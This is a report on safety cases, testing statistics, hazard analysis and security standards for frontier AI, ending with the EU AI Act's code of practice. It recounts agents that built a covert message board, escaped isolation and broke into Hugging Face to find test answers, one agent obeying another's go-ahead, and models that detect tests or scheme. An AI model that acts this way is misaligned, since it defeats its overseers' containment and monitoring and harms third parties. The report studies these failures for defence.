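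Engineers can estimate failure rates for valves and relays from records of how similar parts wear out. Because software doesn't wear out, and a bug causes the same failure whenever the same conditions occur, IEC 61508 instead sets out methods of developing and checking software for each safety integrity level (SIL). Following these methods doesn't prove that the finished program fails as rarely as its SIL requires, and Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that engineers have long had reservations about SILs.

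They still see a possible counterpart in the levels that frontier developers have defined, such as Anthropic's AI Safety Levels. Despite the similar names, Anthropic's levels connect a model's abilities to the safeguards it needs, whereas a safety integrity level (SIL) specifies how often a safeguard may fail. A SIL for frontier AI would, for example, require a filter to miss no more than one in 10,000 requests for help with making a pathogen.

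### How many clean tests a target needs

The obvious way to show that a model meets such a target is to test it many times. Suppose it gives a dangerous answer to a fraction p of queries, and that the trials are independent, so that the result of one tells us nothing about the next. The chance of n clean trials in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after n clean trials, statisticians usually set this chance at 5%:

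(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1%. Reaching the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million per query takes about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one fails.

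The same formula works for hours of operation. Showing a rate below 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures an hour, the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4, takes about 3 × 10⁸ hours without such a failure, or some 34,000 years. Aviation regulators usually set a stricter target, one in a billion flight hours, for failures that would destroy an airliner. Manufacturers can't test for that directly, so they combine the failure rates of separate parts. If three independent systems each fail once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours.

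AI developers can copy a model, so the number of trials is a smaller obstacle for them than for a valve manufacturer. They could run 34,000 copies for a year, and three million short queries would not take long. However, the formula also assumes that the trials resemble real use and that somebody notices every failure. If an automated grader catches only half of the dangerous answers, three million apparently clean trials show only that the rate is below one in 500,000.

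### Why clean tests prove less about a frontier model

The 34,000 copies have the same flaws. A situation that leads one copy to act dangerously will probably lead the others to do so too, so giving them all the same task is closer to repeating one test than to running 34,000 separate tests. The developer has to vary the tasks, but can only vary them in ways it has thought of.

Attackers also choose their inputs. Suppose one phrasing in a billion gets past a model's safeguards. A test of three million random queries would almost certainly find none of these phrasings, and the tester would report a failure rate below one in a million. But an attacker searches for them, and once somebody posts one online, many others can use it within hours. Valves don't have this problem, because the pressure in a tank isn't chosen to make them fail.

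Test results also apply only to the version that the developer tested. A retrained model needs new trials, and an old model may need them too if it can use new tools or work for longer without supervision. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed in ways the existing tests had not captured when employees tried it. OpenAI paused access while it built new tests and added monitoring. Persistence was part of the problem, because a model that keeps working on a task has more chances to do something unwanted. Running more short trials would not have revealed how the model behaves on a project that lasts for days.

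The last difficulty is that a model may recognise when it is being tested, which Bengio and colleagues report is increasingly common. Suppose a model recognises 90% of its trials as tests and always behaves well when it does. Only 300,000 of the three million trials are then informative, and the upper bound is one in 100,000 instead of one in a million. If it recognises every trial, the results are no evidence of how it behaves when it thinks its actions are real. The tester usually doesn't know what share of the trials the model recognised.

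Combining safeguards has a similar weakness. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, meant to reduce dependence on any one of them. If a filter and a monitor each miss one attack in 100, together they miss one in 10,000, provided that their misses are unrelated. But a disguised request that gets past the filter may well get past the monitor too, especially if similar models run both.

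Testing is still worthwhile, because a single dangerous answer disproves a claim that a model never gives one. But a developer that wants to claim a very low failure rate has to explain, in the argument of its safety case, why its tests are representative, why the model had not detected that it was being tested and why its safeguards would not fail together.

### Safety by design

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, think frontier AI researchers use the term "safety case" without having adopted much of the method. Those researchers justify safety cases partly by their record in other industries, but the York team argues that this record is relevant only if AI researchers also adopt the techniques that produced it.

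They mainly criticize the timing of most proposals for frontier AI, in which the developer builds a model, tests it and then argues that it is safe to release. In aerospace, engineers can argue that an engine is safe because they designed it to avoid particular hazards, and test results are only part of their evidence. A safety case of this kind begins before development and continues until the system is retired. For frontier AI, it would cover decisions such as whether to remove information about weapons from the training data, and whether to adopt a design that makes a model's reasoning harder to read.

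Feakins and colleagues also find faults in how the safety arguments are built. One published template goes straight from evidence to the claim that a model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, without explaining why that evidence is enough. Another paper covers only harms of billions of dollars or thousands of deaths. They ask whether a model with the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when the expected damage reaches that threshold, and who decides.

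The alternative is a sketch of a safety case for the claim that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The two hazards it covers are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. For each hazard, the case includes controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. With weapons, for example, the developer accepts that it can't remove every relevant fact from the training data, so it trains the model to refuse harmful requests. When it finds that this doesn't always work, it also trains the model to reason about safety rules. A named "risk owner" then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

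In an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, this last kind of training cut the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. IEC 61508 requires at least a tenfold reduction in risk for SIL 1. The measured reduction in scheming also depends on test scenarios, which have the problems described above.

The criticism of timing is mostly right, although Buhl and colleagues did count training as part of development. But the comparison with aerospace also weakens the York team's argument. An engineer can usually calculate how a thicker fan blade will respond to a bird strike, while a developer that changes a model's training often can't predict the effect without testing. Evidence from design decisions is therefore weaker for a model than for an engine. The York team itself expects many quantitative methods, including mathematical proof that software is correct,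 to work poorly on models this complex. Its sketch also takes its evidence from published research instead of the records of one real system, and parts of it are unfinished.

### A hazard analysis of an AI company

A safety case can only address hazards that someone has identified. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that frontier developers described workshops, discussions and expert forecasts but no systematic method for identifying hazards. Engineers in aviation, rail and defence use one such method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every part works as designed.

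Mylius applied it to the scenario in a published safety case sketch, not to a real deployment. In that scenario, an AI company uses a language-model agent for its own research but doesn't know whether it can trust the agent. Other models and a human auditor check the agent's work. The danger is that the agent sends the company's confidential code to outsiders.

The analyst first lists the losses to avoid and the hazards that could cause them. Mylius listed six losses and drew on 18 hazards, then followed one of each through the analysis. The analyst then maps who or what controls each process and what information comes back to the controller. Next, the analyst asks whether each control action could be unsafe if nobody takes it, if somebody takes it wrongly, if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if it lasts too long or too short a time. Finally, the analyst works out why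 each unsafe case might happen.

Shutting down the agent is one such action. It becomes unsafe if staff notice an attempted theft of code but delay the shutdown. Mylius suggests they might delay because they are under pressure to finish a project, and the security team might object but have no authority to overrule the head of research. This can happen without any software failure. Mylius also identifies technical causes, such as a bug that stops a command from clearing the agent's memory, with no check to reveal the problem. In a third scenario, the agent persuades the human auditor to approve suspicious work, and nobody reviews the auditor's decision.

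Testing the model alone would be unlikely to reveal that the security team lacks authority. But Mylius compared STPA only with a sketch that wasn't meant to be exhaustive, and accepts that another systematic method might find the same causes. The study therefore shows that STPA can find causes that unstructured discussion may miss, but not how often it does.

The method also produces no probabilities, and its results depend on how accurately the analyst maps the company. Mylius examined only four unsafe actions in detail and left out pre-deployment testing. Developers may also object to the amount of work. Two Google engineers once spent five months, part-time, applying STPA to the reliability of a service. They found defects that would probably have led to at least four fewer major incidents if they had been discovered earlier. This suggests that a pilot would take a manageable amount of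 staff time, though the engineers were not studying frontier AI safety. Mylius recommends a pilot and wants developers to publish their hazard analysis method so that outsiders can judge what it might miss.

### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

OpenAI began to connect safety cases to training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. In August, OpenAI reported that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores.) OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it checked its safeguards in smaller runs.

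On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that "structured safety documentation should be required" before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. This is weaker than requiring safety cases, which OpenAI calls an aspiration. OpenAI doubts that safety cases for AI models can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities bring new and complex behaviour.

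The guidelines include some measures against the problems with testing. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that would block a run. They should also record agents' actions in storage that nobody can alter, and have a monitoring system that alerts a person on call and pauses the run before it causes harm. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model. Earlier proposals for safety cases mostly concentrated on release and left out training.

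Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* summarises other guidelines that deal with the organisation. Under these, staff would imagine how a run could go wrong and write down their dissents, and the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would all have to approve the run. This partly addresses the lack of authority of Mylius's security team, provided that the head of safety can actually refuse.

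Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI policy closely, thought the full list would be far better than current practice but wouldn't amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced systems. He was uneasy about relying on lists of risks and safeguards, which may leave out the one that matters. He also wanted OpenAI to count a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. A reviewer who saw only successful escapes couldn't distinguish a model that made 50 escape attempts, all blocked by a sandbox, from one that made none, though the two are clearly not equally safe.

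In November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and again before release. Its Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. The advisory group already reviewed reports on models' capabilities and safeguards under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). Both bodies belong to OpenAI or its parent foundation, so outsiders still depend on what the company publishes.

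Most published examples of safety cases for frontier AI are templates and sketches. Feakins and colleagues list eleven papers and two company policies, and report that none of the research they cite had gone through formal peer review. A pilot report that Anthropic published in October 2025 comes closer to a safety case for a real model. It assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 would sabotage the company's work or contribute to a catastrophe in other ways, and concluded that this risk was very low but not negligible. METR, an outside reviewer, agreed with the conclusion but not with every step of the argument. Anthropic called the document a risk report instead of a safety case, partly because the aim was to estimate the risk rather than to show that it was acceptable.

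### Argument or persuasion

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks developers should publish risk reports instead of safety cases. He worries that safety cases harm people's reasoning, because a company that sets out to show its model is safe will look for evidence that it is. Without agreed standards of evidence, the company can write a convincing document about almost any model.

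Safety cases can fail even in a well-regulated field. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe because the type had flown for 30 years. They treated the work as paperwork and left many hazards open or unclassified, a result safety engineers call "paper safety".

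Feakins and colleagues accept the danger but think it comes from doing safety cases badly. They think a good safety case collects evidence about risks throughout development, which is close to what Greenblatt wants. This reply somewhat understates the difficulty. The Nimrod safety case was bad even though the Ministry of Defence had standards for safety cases, experienced contractors and an independent adviser, and frontier developers have less to guide them.

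A better defence is that critics can examine a written argument and find its weaknesses. Mylius's study supports this. Mylius had only a published sketch and no access to any company's systems, but could still point out that the argument depended on a memory reset that worked and an auditor who couldn't be persuaded. A short statement that the company monitors its agents would not have revealed either assumption. But finding them took an outsider with a systematic method, and outsiders can do little about such assumptions unless they have influence over the company.

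A safety case is easier to challenge when there are agreed standards for its evidence. Suppose Birch writes one claiming that its model adds little to the risk of a biological attack. A reviewer can see that the claim depends on a comparison with a competitor's model and on a trial too small to rule out a real effect. ISO/IEC 42001 didn't require Birch to present these two facts together. But if no standard specifies an acceptable baseline or a minimum trial size, Birch can reply that the reviewer is just being cautious.

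OpenAI seems to agree that AI safety cases lack a common standard of evidence. In September it argued that international standards could create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence" and baselines for how rigorous safeguards should be, according to a passage quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to form a standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz. Until someone writes these definitions, a careful reviewer can spot a weak argument in a safety case but has no agreed basis for rejecting it.

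Another safeguard against persuasion is to have someone argue the opposite. One early paper on safety cases for AI suggested that reviewers should also read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases. Those objections are a reason for caution, but a company that has spent months and a great deal of money on a model has a strong incentive to find it safe, so an opposing argument is still useful. OpenAI's written dissents provide some of that argument, if the reviewer gets to read them.

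### What a reviewer would need to see

A reviewer first needs to know which version of the model the safety case covers, which tools the model can use, who can use it, and what changes would make the case invalid. The reviewer also needs the full list of hazards, including those the company considered and dismissed, and the method used to identify them. Otherwise the reviewer can't tell whether the company overlooked a danger or judged it unimportant.

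Besides the number of clean trials in each important test, the reviewer has to know how the testers chose the inputs, how long skilled attackers spent trying to break the safeguards, and how many known failures the grader missed. Results from abandoned or repeated tests also matter, because a company that runs 20 versions of a trial can easily find one that looks reassuring. Estimates of how often the model recognised a test matter too, along with an explanation of how the company made them.

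Summaries can hide all of this, so the reviewer should be able to pick samples from the unalterable records that OpenAI recommends and test the model directly. To check whether safeguards fail together, the reviewer could plant simulated attacks and see which get past every layer. Interviews with staff could help show whether the person responsible for stopping a run can do so without permission from the person responsible for finishing it.

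The reviewer also needs to know who accepted the remaining risk, on what evidence, and who disagreed. The reviewer needs this information before the run continues or the model is released, and must be independent enough to give an unwelcome answer. Even then, the answer may not be binding. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026), a Greek report on OpenAI's plan for international standards, notes that the company doesn't intend them as a system of licensing, compulsory pre-release review or model approval. National governments would decide whether to write the standards into law. A reviewer who found a serious gap in a safety case could therefore stop a release only in a country that gave reviewers that power.

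## Information-security standards applied to model weights and AI agents

A safety case may claim that nobody can steal the model and that the model can't leave the systems its developer runs it on. These claims are easier to check than most because they concern ordinary computers. To steal a model, a thief needs its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The weights are stored in files, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. Detailed information-security standards for protecting files and networks have existed for two decades.

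### A catalogue and a management system

Proposals for protecting frontier AI borrow mostly from two texts, one of which is Special Publication 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls such as locking an account after several wrong passwords. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) reports that the catalogue lists 1,000 controls in 20 families.

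No system needs all 1,000 controls. NIST publishes three starting selections, called baselines, for systems whose failure would cause low, moderate or high damage. US federal agencies have to start from one and adjust it. Many controls also leave values for each organisation to fill in, such as the number of wrong password attempts allowed, so two companies can adopt the same control and get quite different protection.

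ISO/IEC 27001 is the security counterpart of ISO/IEC 42001, with the same main clauses and the same kind of certification audit. Its annex lists 93 controls but covers logging in only a few sentences, while NIST SP 800-53 has a whole family of logging controls. A company can use ISO/IEC 27001 to get a certificate that customers recognise, but its engineers will find more detail in SP 800-53.

### How an overlay changes a catalogue

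Neither text mentions model weights. Security specialists adapt SP 800-53 to a new setting by writing an overlay, a list of changes to a baseline set of controls. They add controls, remove those that don't apply, fill in values the standard leaves blank, and explain how to interpret controls in the new setting.

Suppose Birch keeps its weights on a research cluster and starts from the moderate baseline. The baseline requires Birch to control traffic at the edge of its network but doesn't limit how much data may leave. RAND recommended such limits for the best-protected models in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. If the weights take up two terabytes and an overlay caps outgoing traffic at one megabyte a second, a thief who controls the whole cluster would still need 23 days to copy them over the network. A cluster that sends out only text might be able to work under that cap, though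 a film studio couldn't.

Overlays can also build on one another. The *SL5 Control Catalog*, a web page that applies SP 800-53 to frontier AI, starts from the US Defense Department's standard for cloud providers that handle secret information. That standard combines a set of controls for systems whose compromise would do great damage with three sets of additions. Where two sets conflict, the later one prevails. The catalogue then changes some of the selections and adds new controls.

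### A proposal from 2023 and what followed

In October 2023, AI had no detailed catalogue like SP 800-53. Ee and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, suggested that developers borrow three ways of checking for gaps in their defences, reasoning that no single defence is reliable enough alone.

A functional approach starts from the activities that any organisation needs, such as assigning responsibility or vetting insiders, and attaches outcomes and controls to each. These activities help against threats that nobody has foreseen, but the approach gives little guidance on which to do first. A lifecycle approach goes through development stage by stage. This encourages engineers to fix problems early but can miss work that spans every stage. A threat-based approach collects the techniques attackers use and looks for a defence against each. It would draw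 on ATLAS, a database of attacks on AI systems kept by MITRE, an American non-profit. Ee and colleagues wanted to extend ATLAS to attacks that people carry out with AI models.

They recommended starting with the functional approach because NIST had already published a general framework for AI risk. They illustrated the functional and lifecycle approaches by applying them to the voluntary commitments that leading developers made in July 2023. The commitments had gaps in governance, in reviews before release, and in monitoring and incident response after release.

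Some of the requested guidance now exists. NIST has published a profile of secure development practices for producers of AI models, which fits the lifecycle approach, and MITRE has linked the threats in ATLAS to NIST's security controls. The detailed catalogue is taking longer. In August 2025, NIST proposed five SP 800-53 overlays for AI, including two for agents and one for AI developers. Digital Health Insights reported that NIST expected to publish a first draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began that October.

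A year later, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* listed a concept paper and one annotated outline, but no draft overlay. The outline covers predictive AI, such as a model that flags suspicious payments. Of the systems in the project, this is about the least similar to a frontier agent. NIST updated the page in October 2026 to change the project's name, because an executive order directed agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

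In the outline, NIST (2026) assumes that an organisation has already implemented the moderate baseline. This assumption keeps an overlay short and is reasonable for a bank with a fraud detector, but the moderate baseline is a low starting point for a developer whose weights a foreign intelligence service might want.

### Security levels for model weights

RAND's report ranks protection by the strongest attacker it would probably stop.

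| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | $1,000 over several days |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professionals | One skilled person for several weeks, with $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experienced people for several months, with $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state-level attackers | 100 people for a year, with $10 million |
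| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people for several years, with $1 billion |

Unlike the frontier developers' capability thresholds, each level usefully specifies an opponent and its budget. But a developer can't prove it has reached SL5 by citing the definition. RAND used expert judgement to suggest measures for each level, and other groups have since tried to write SL5 as a list of controls.

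The most developed attempt is the SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), an overlay on SP 800-53 with 43 controls in ten families. The task force is a non-profit founded in March 2025, and about 100 people work on its technical side, including security engineers from frontier developers and specialists from government. It began with buildings, hardware and staff because a developer that wants SL5 by 2028 or 2029 has to plan these years ahead. A data centre's distance from a public road, for example, is harder to change later than a password rule.

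The SL5 Task Force notes that current AI chips fall short of its requirements and that their makers' security assumptions leave out physical attacks. An attacker with $1 billion could presumably arrange one. The overlay is therefore partly a list of things the industry still has to build. A developer that followed all 43 controls today would also have to show that together they stop an attack by a state.

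### An insider that nobody recruited

Most of this work assumes that the danger comes from people, such as an outsider who breaks in or an employee who takes a bribe, and that software does what its operator tells it unless it has a bug. But an AI agent chooses its own steps towards a goal, often with the access of an employee, and it can misuse that access without anyone having attacked or corrupted it.

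Companies guard against disloyal staff by checking their backgrounds and looking for debts or grievances, and the risk of losing their jobs or going to prison deters staff. None of this works on an agent, but a developer can read much of an agent's written reasoning and put copies of it through the same temptation a thousand times, which it can't do with an engineer. A good standard for agents would use both methods.

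The fullest official guidance so far is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian government's cyber agency, ASD's ACSC, wrote with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. The agencies want organisations to handle AI within their existing security frameworks because AI systems are still IT systems. They also warn that governance designed for people doesn't always work for AI agents and that the relevant standards are immature. In one of their examples, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might turn off security updates to avoid restarts.

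The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks and never to give them broad access. A hospital can follow this advice, but a frontier developer can't follow it fully because it has to find out whether its agents can carry out cyberattacks, which it does by having them attempt such attacks.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published further advice on 20 August, after several incidents in which AI models took unapproved actions. The agency recommends isolated environments, human oversight and tight control of access, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. It also wants organisations to be able to shut an agent down in an emergency, as CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports. The advice is interim while the agency works on formal guidance.

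### The Hugging Face incident

The most serious of these incidents began with OpenAI's tests of how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The company had turned off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, so it relied heavily on isolation. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents had begun leaving notes for one another on this service during training in May, and had found a way through it to the internet. In early July their activity crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July, and by the next day agents had restored the message board and their internet access. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to look for solutions to their test. They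 ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's August technical report.

The test itself contributed to the problem. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Instead of giving up, the agents kept looking for another way to succeed. Some declined to take part and wrote that the activity was unethical.

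These details come mainly from OpenAI, which had reasons to present its response favourably. However, it had the security company CrowdStrike check key findings, and its account includes several embarrassing facts about missed warnings.

### Access control

The least-privilege control in SP 800-53 limits users, and processes acting for them, to the access they need for their tasks. An AI agent is such a process, so the control already applies to it. SP 800-53 also has controls for identifying users and services individually.

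OpenAI had given many of its research workloads the same credential for the internal service. Any agent with that credential could read and write in the same places, so the message board required no break-in. Shared credentials also make it harder to work out afterwards which agent did what. OpenAI stopped giving new workloads the shared credential in early July, though a competent reviewer could have recommended that change in May.

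Existing controls cover instructions between agents less well, because access controls determine what a system allows but not whose instructions an agent accepts. In one case, an agent hesitated because an action looked unauthorised. Another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission.

The six agencies recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic identity and recording every permission one agent passes to another, with an expiry time. These measures would help investigators and limit formal delegation, but an agent could still trust a message on an unofficial board. OpenAI is therefore also training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation in February 2026. But in IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government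 help?*, David Soto, the security chief at Trellix, called the government's efforts "barely starting".

### Boundary protection

SP 800-53 requires organisations to monitor and control communications at a system's outer edge and at important internal boundaries. This covers the route the agents used, because the software service sat on such a boundary and had its own internet connection.

OpenAI had tested the isolated environment and considered it sound. The agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws in the service, and no written control can guarantee that software has no such flaws. OpenAI concluded that it needs several independent barriers, so that a single failure doesn't let agents out, and that it has to keep testing them because its systems change constantly. Security engineers have recommended both for years, but agents can try many combinations of small weaknesses faster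 than any human team can.

The message board was also a boundary failure, since agents on different tasks were supposed to work separately. SP 800-53 has a control for this too, covert channel analysis, in which engineers look for ways that parts of a system could pass information unnoticed. But none of NIST's three baselines includes it, so a developer could have adopted the high baseline in full without looking for a hidden message board. An overlay for AI developers could add this control.

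### Logging

SP 800-53 requires organisations to record important events, review the records and protect them from tampering. On 27 June, more than a week before the crash, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious network activity. Staff traced it to agents in a cybersecurity test that were using the internal service as a message board, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI had the records it needed, so more logging of the usual kind would have made little difference.

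A newer kind of monitoring, in which AI models read other models' written reasoning and flag signs of cheating or sabotage, might have helped. OpenAI uses such monitors but wasn't running them on the tests in question. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, though this is probably generous because OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight. Such monitoring would still add to SP 800-53, which has no control on reading a program's reasoning because ordinary programs don't write any down.

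Agents also produce far more records than people can read. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, an Arabic summary of an article sponsored by the security company BeyondTrust, cites the company's finding that coding agents asked to run 1.28 million commands in four weeks. They had received only about 132,000 requests, so each led to nearly ten commands on average. BeyondTrust sells products for this problem, but the ratio is plausible.

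### Incident reporting

SP 800-53 requires staff to report suspected incidents to the organisation's response team within a period that the organisation sets. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled the crash in July didn't know that the board existed or understand why it mattered. The duty to report depends on staff recognising an incident, and staff who run difficult tests all day could easily mistake an agent's odd behaviour for a research finding.

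On 16 October, NIST and two other American agencies issued a guide to handling incidents involving rogue AI agents, with practices that run from preparation to reporting, according to *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026). The guide defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker directed and that could undermine controls, policies or human oversight. The BeyondTrust article objects that this definition excludes agents that an attacker has tricked, because investigators often can't tell at first whether there was an attacker. Responders could treat every case as a control incident until they know more.

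The standards are weaker on reporting to people outside the company. Hugging Face discovered the break-in itself and announced it on 16 July, and OpenAI realised on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. SP 800-53 leaves each organisation to decide which outside authorities it informs. An opinion piece by the co-founder of a security company, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026), argues that the October guide doesn't solve the problem either and leaves victims exposed.

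OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An assessor can check compliance by comparing timestamps. Thirty minutes may be too slow, because some attacks with AI agents go from first access to stolen data in minutes, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026). OpenAI eventually wants severe alerts to shut the activity down automatically.

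### What an assessor can verify

Many security claims are easier to check than a claim that a model adds little to the risk of a biological attack. NIST's assessment guide for SP 800-53 gives assessors three methods: examining documents and settings, interviewing staff, and testing. An assessor could have looked at OpenAI's settings in June and seen that many workloads shared a credential. The assessor could also plant a fake alert at two in the morning to see who responds, or hire penetration testers, who try to break in with permission.

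An assessor finds these problems only if the assessment covers the right systems at the right time. The failure was in a research environment, and OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its products or customers' data, so a certificate for those products alone could have remained valid throughout. Agents wrote their first message on 12 May, and OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July, 69 days later. A one-day audit at a random time of year would have had about a 19% chance of falling in that period.

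Penetration tests support only limited claims about security against powerful attackers. Three testers working for a month put in three person-months, while the 1,000 people in RAND's SL5 attacker would put in 24,000 over two years. A clean result from the small team shows that the developer has fixed the obvious weaknesses, but it is weak evidence that the developer could stop an attacker with 8,000 times as much labour and techniques that aren't public. Past attacks don't provide that evidence either, because a state that steals a model's weights may leave no sign of the theft.

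An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate doesn't show that a company can resist attacks by a state, because the company decides which attackers to plan for. Neither does a SOC 2 report, which many cloud customers request and which comes from accounting. To test a claim of SL4 or SL5 security, a government would probably have to lend its own hackers, since few others can imitate a state's attacks.

### Is security the easiest field to borrow from?

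There is a good case that existing information-security standards suit model weights and AI agents. Ee and colleagues chose cybersecurity as their model because it offers unusually rich material. Weights are files, and engineers can protect them much as they protect other secrets. National agencies also keep recommending familiar measures. In November 2026 the American agency CISA recommended prompt software updates, stronger log-ins, least privilege and divided networks in response to attackers who use AI agents. The NCSC titled its own advice on such attacks *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*.

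The July incident mostly supports this view, at least for containment. Existing standards already covered the shared credential, the indirect route to the internet and the duty to report. OpenAI's problem was more a failure to apply controls to research systems and act on warnings than a lack of controls. A borrowed standard can help with that if someone requires it and checks research systems as well as products.

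But OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Alignment here means the model's own tendency to behave as intended. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, running the model with the instructions and software that customers get made it over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure outside its task. SP 800-53 has no control for alignment. Ee and colleagues' proposed threat-based approach would also have missed the problem, because it covers only hostile people, and nobody was attacking OpenAI or misusing its models.

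Security standards are therefore easier to borrow for protecting weights than for controlling agents, though even for weights, developers cannot yet meet the highest level, SL5. A developer that met SL5 in full would still have to make the largest decision, whether to sell a model that could help someone make a pathogen, because a customer could misuse the model without stealing it.

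## The European Union's code of practice in place of missing standards

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. These risks come from the models' most advanced abilities and could harm health, safety or society on a large scale. A provider that sells such a model in the EU has to justify that decision to a regulator. The Act doesn't specify which tests or safeguards are enough. European legislators normally leave such details to standards, but nobody has written one for these models, so most leading providers rely on a code of practice instead.

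### Duties in the law, details in a standard

EU law prohibits toys with small parts that could choke a young child, and a standard supplies the test. A part fails if it fits entirely inside a small cylinder. The European Commission, the EU's executive, asks CEN and CENELEC to write such standards. If the Commission finds the result satisfactory, it publishes a reference in the EU's Official Journal, and the document becomes a harmonised standard. A toy maker that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities must assume that the toy meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

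The AI Act uses the same method. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that AI standards will bring this presumption only once their references are in the Official Journal. *Standard Setting*, a guide from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, lists six steps in the process, including a formal request, drafting, a round of comments and a vote.

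The process is running late even for the "high-risk" systems that the Act covers, such as software that sorts job applications. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. They asked their AI committee to let a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. A small group works faster but leaves fewer people to object. Separately, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has questioned the committee's transparency, after the Commission told a complainant that the minutes of the committee's meetings could not be released to the general public.

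The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a July 2026 package of amendments, postponed most rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to August 2028. It cites the delayed standards as a reason.

### Nobody has been asked to write the missing standard

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on schedule on 2 August 2025, a year after the Act entered into force. An ISO standard takes at least 18 months, so a standards body working at that pace would have missed the date even if it had started the day the Act entered into force.

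The European Commission's existing request to CEN and CENELEC covers standards for high-risk AI systems, not general-purpose models. Article 40 of the EU AI Act obliges the Commission to request standards for high-risk systems "without undue delay", but for general-purpose models only "as applicable", which allows it to wait. According to MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, the Commission has chosen to test the code of practice first. It has apparently made no formal request for general-purpose model standards since.

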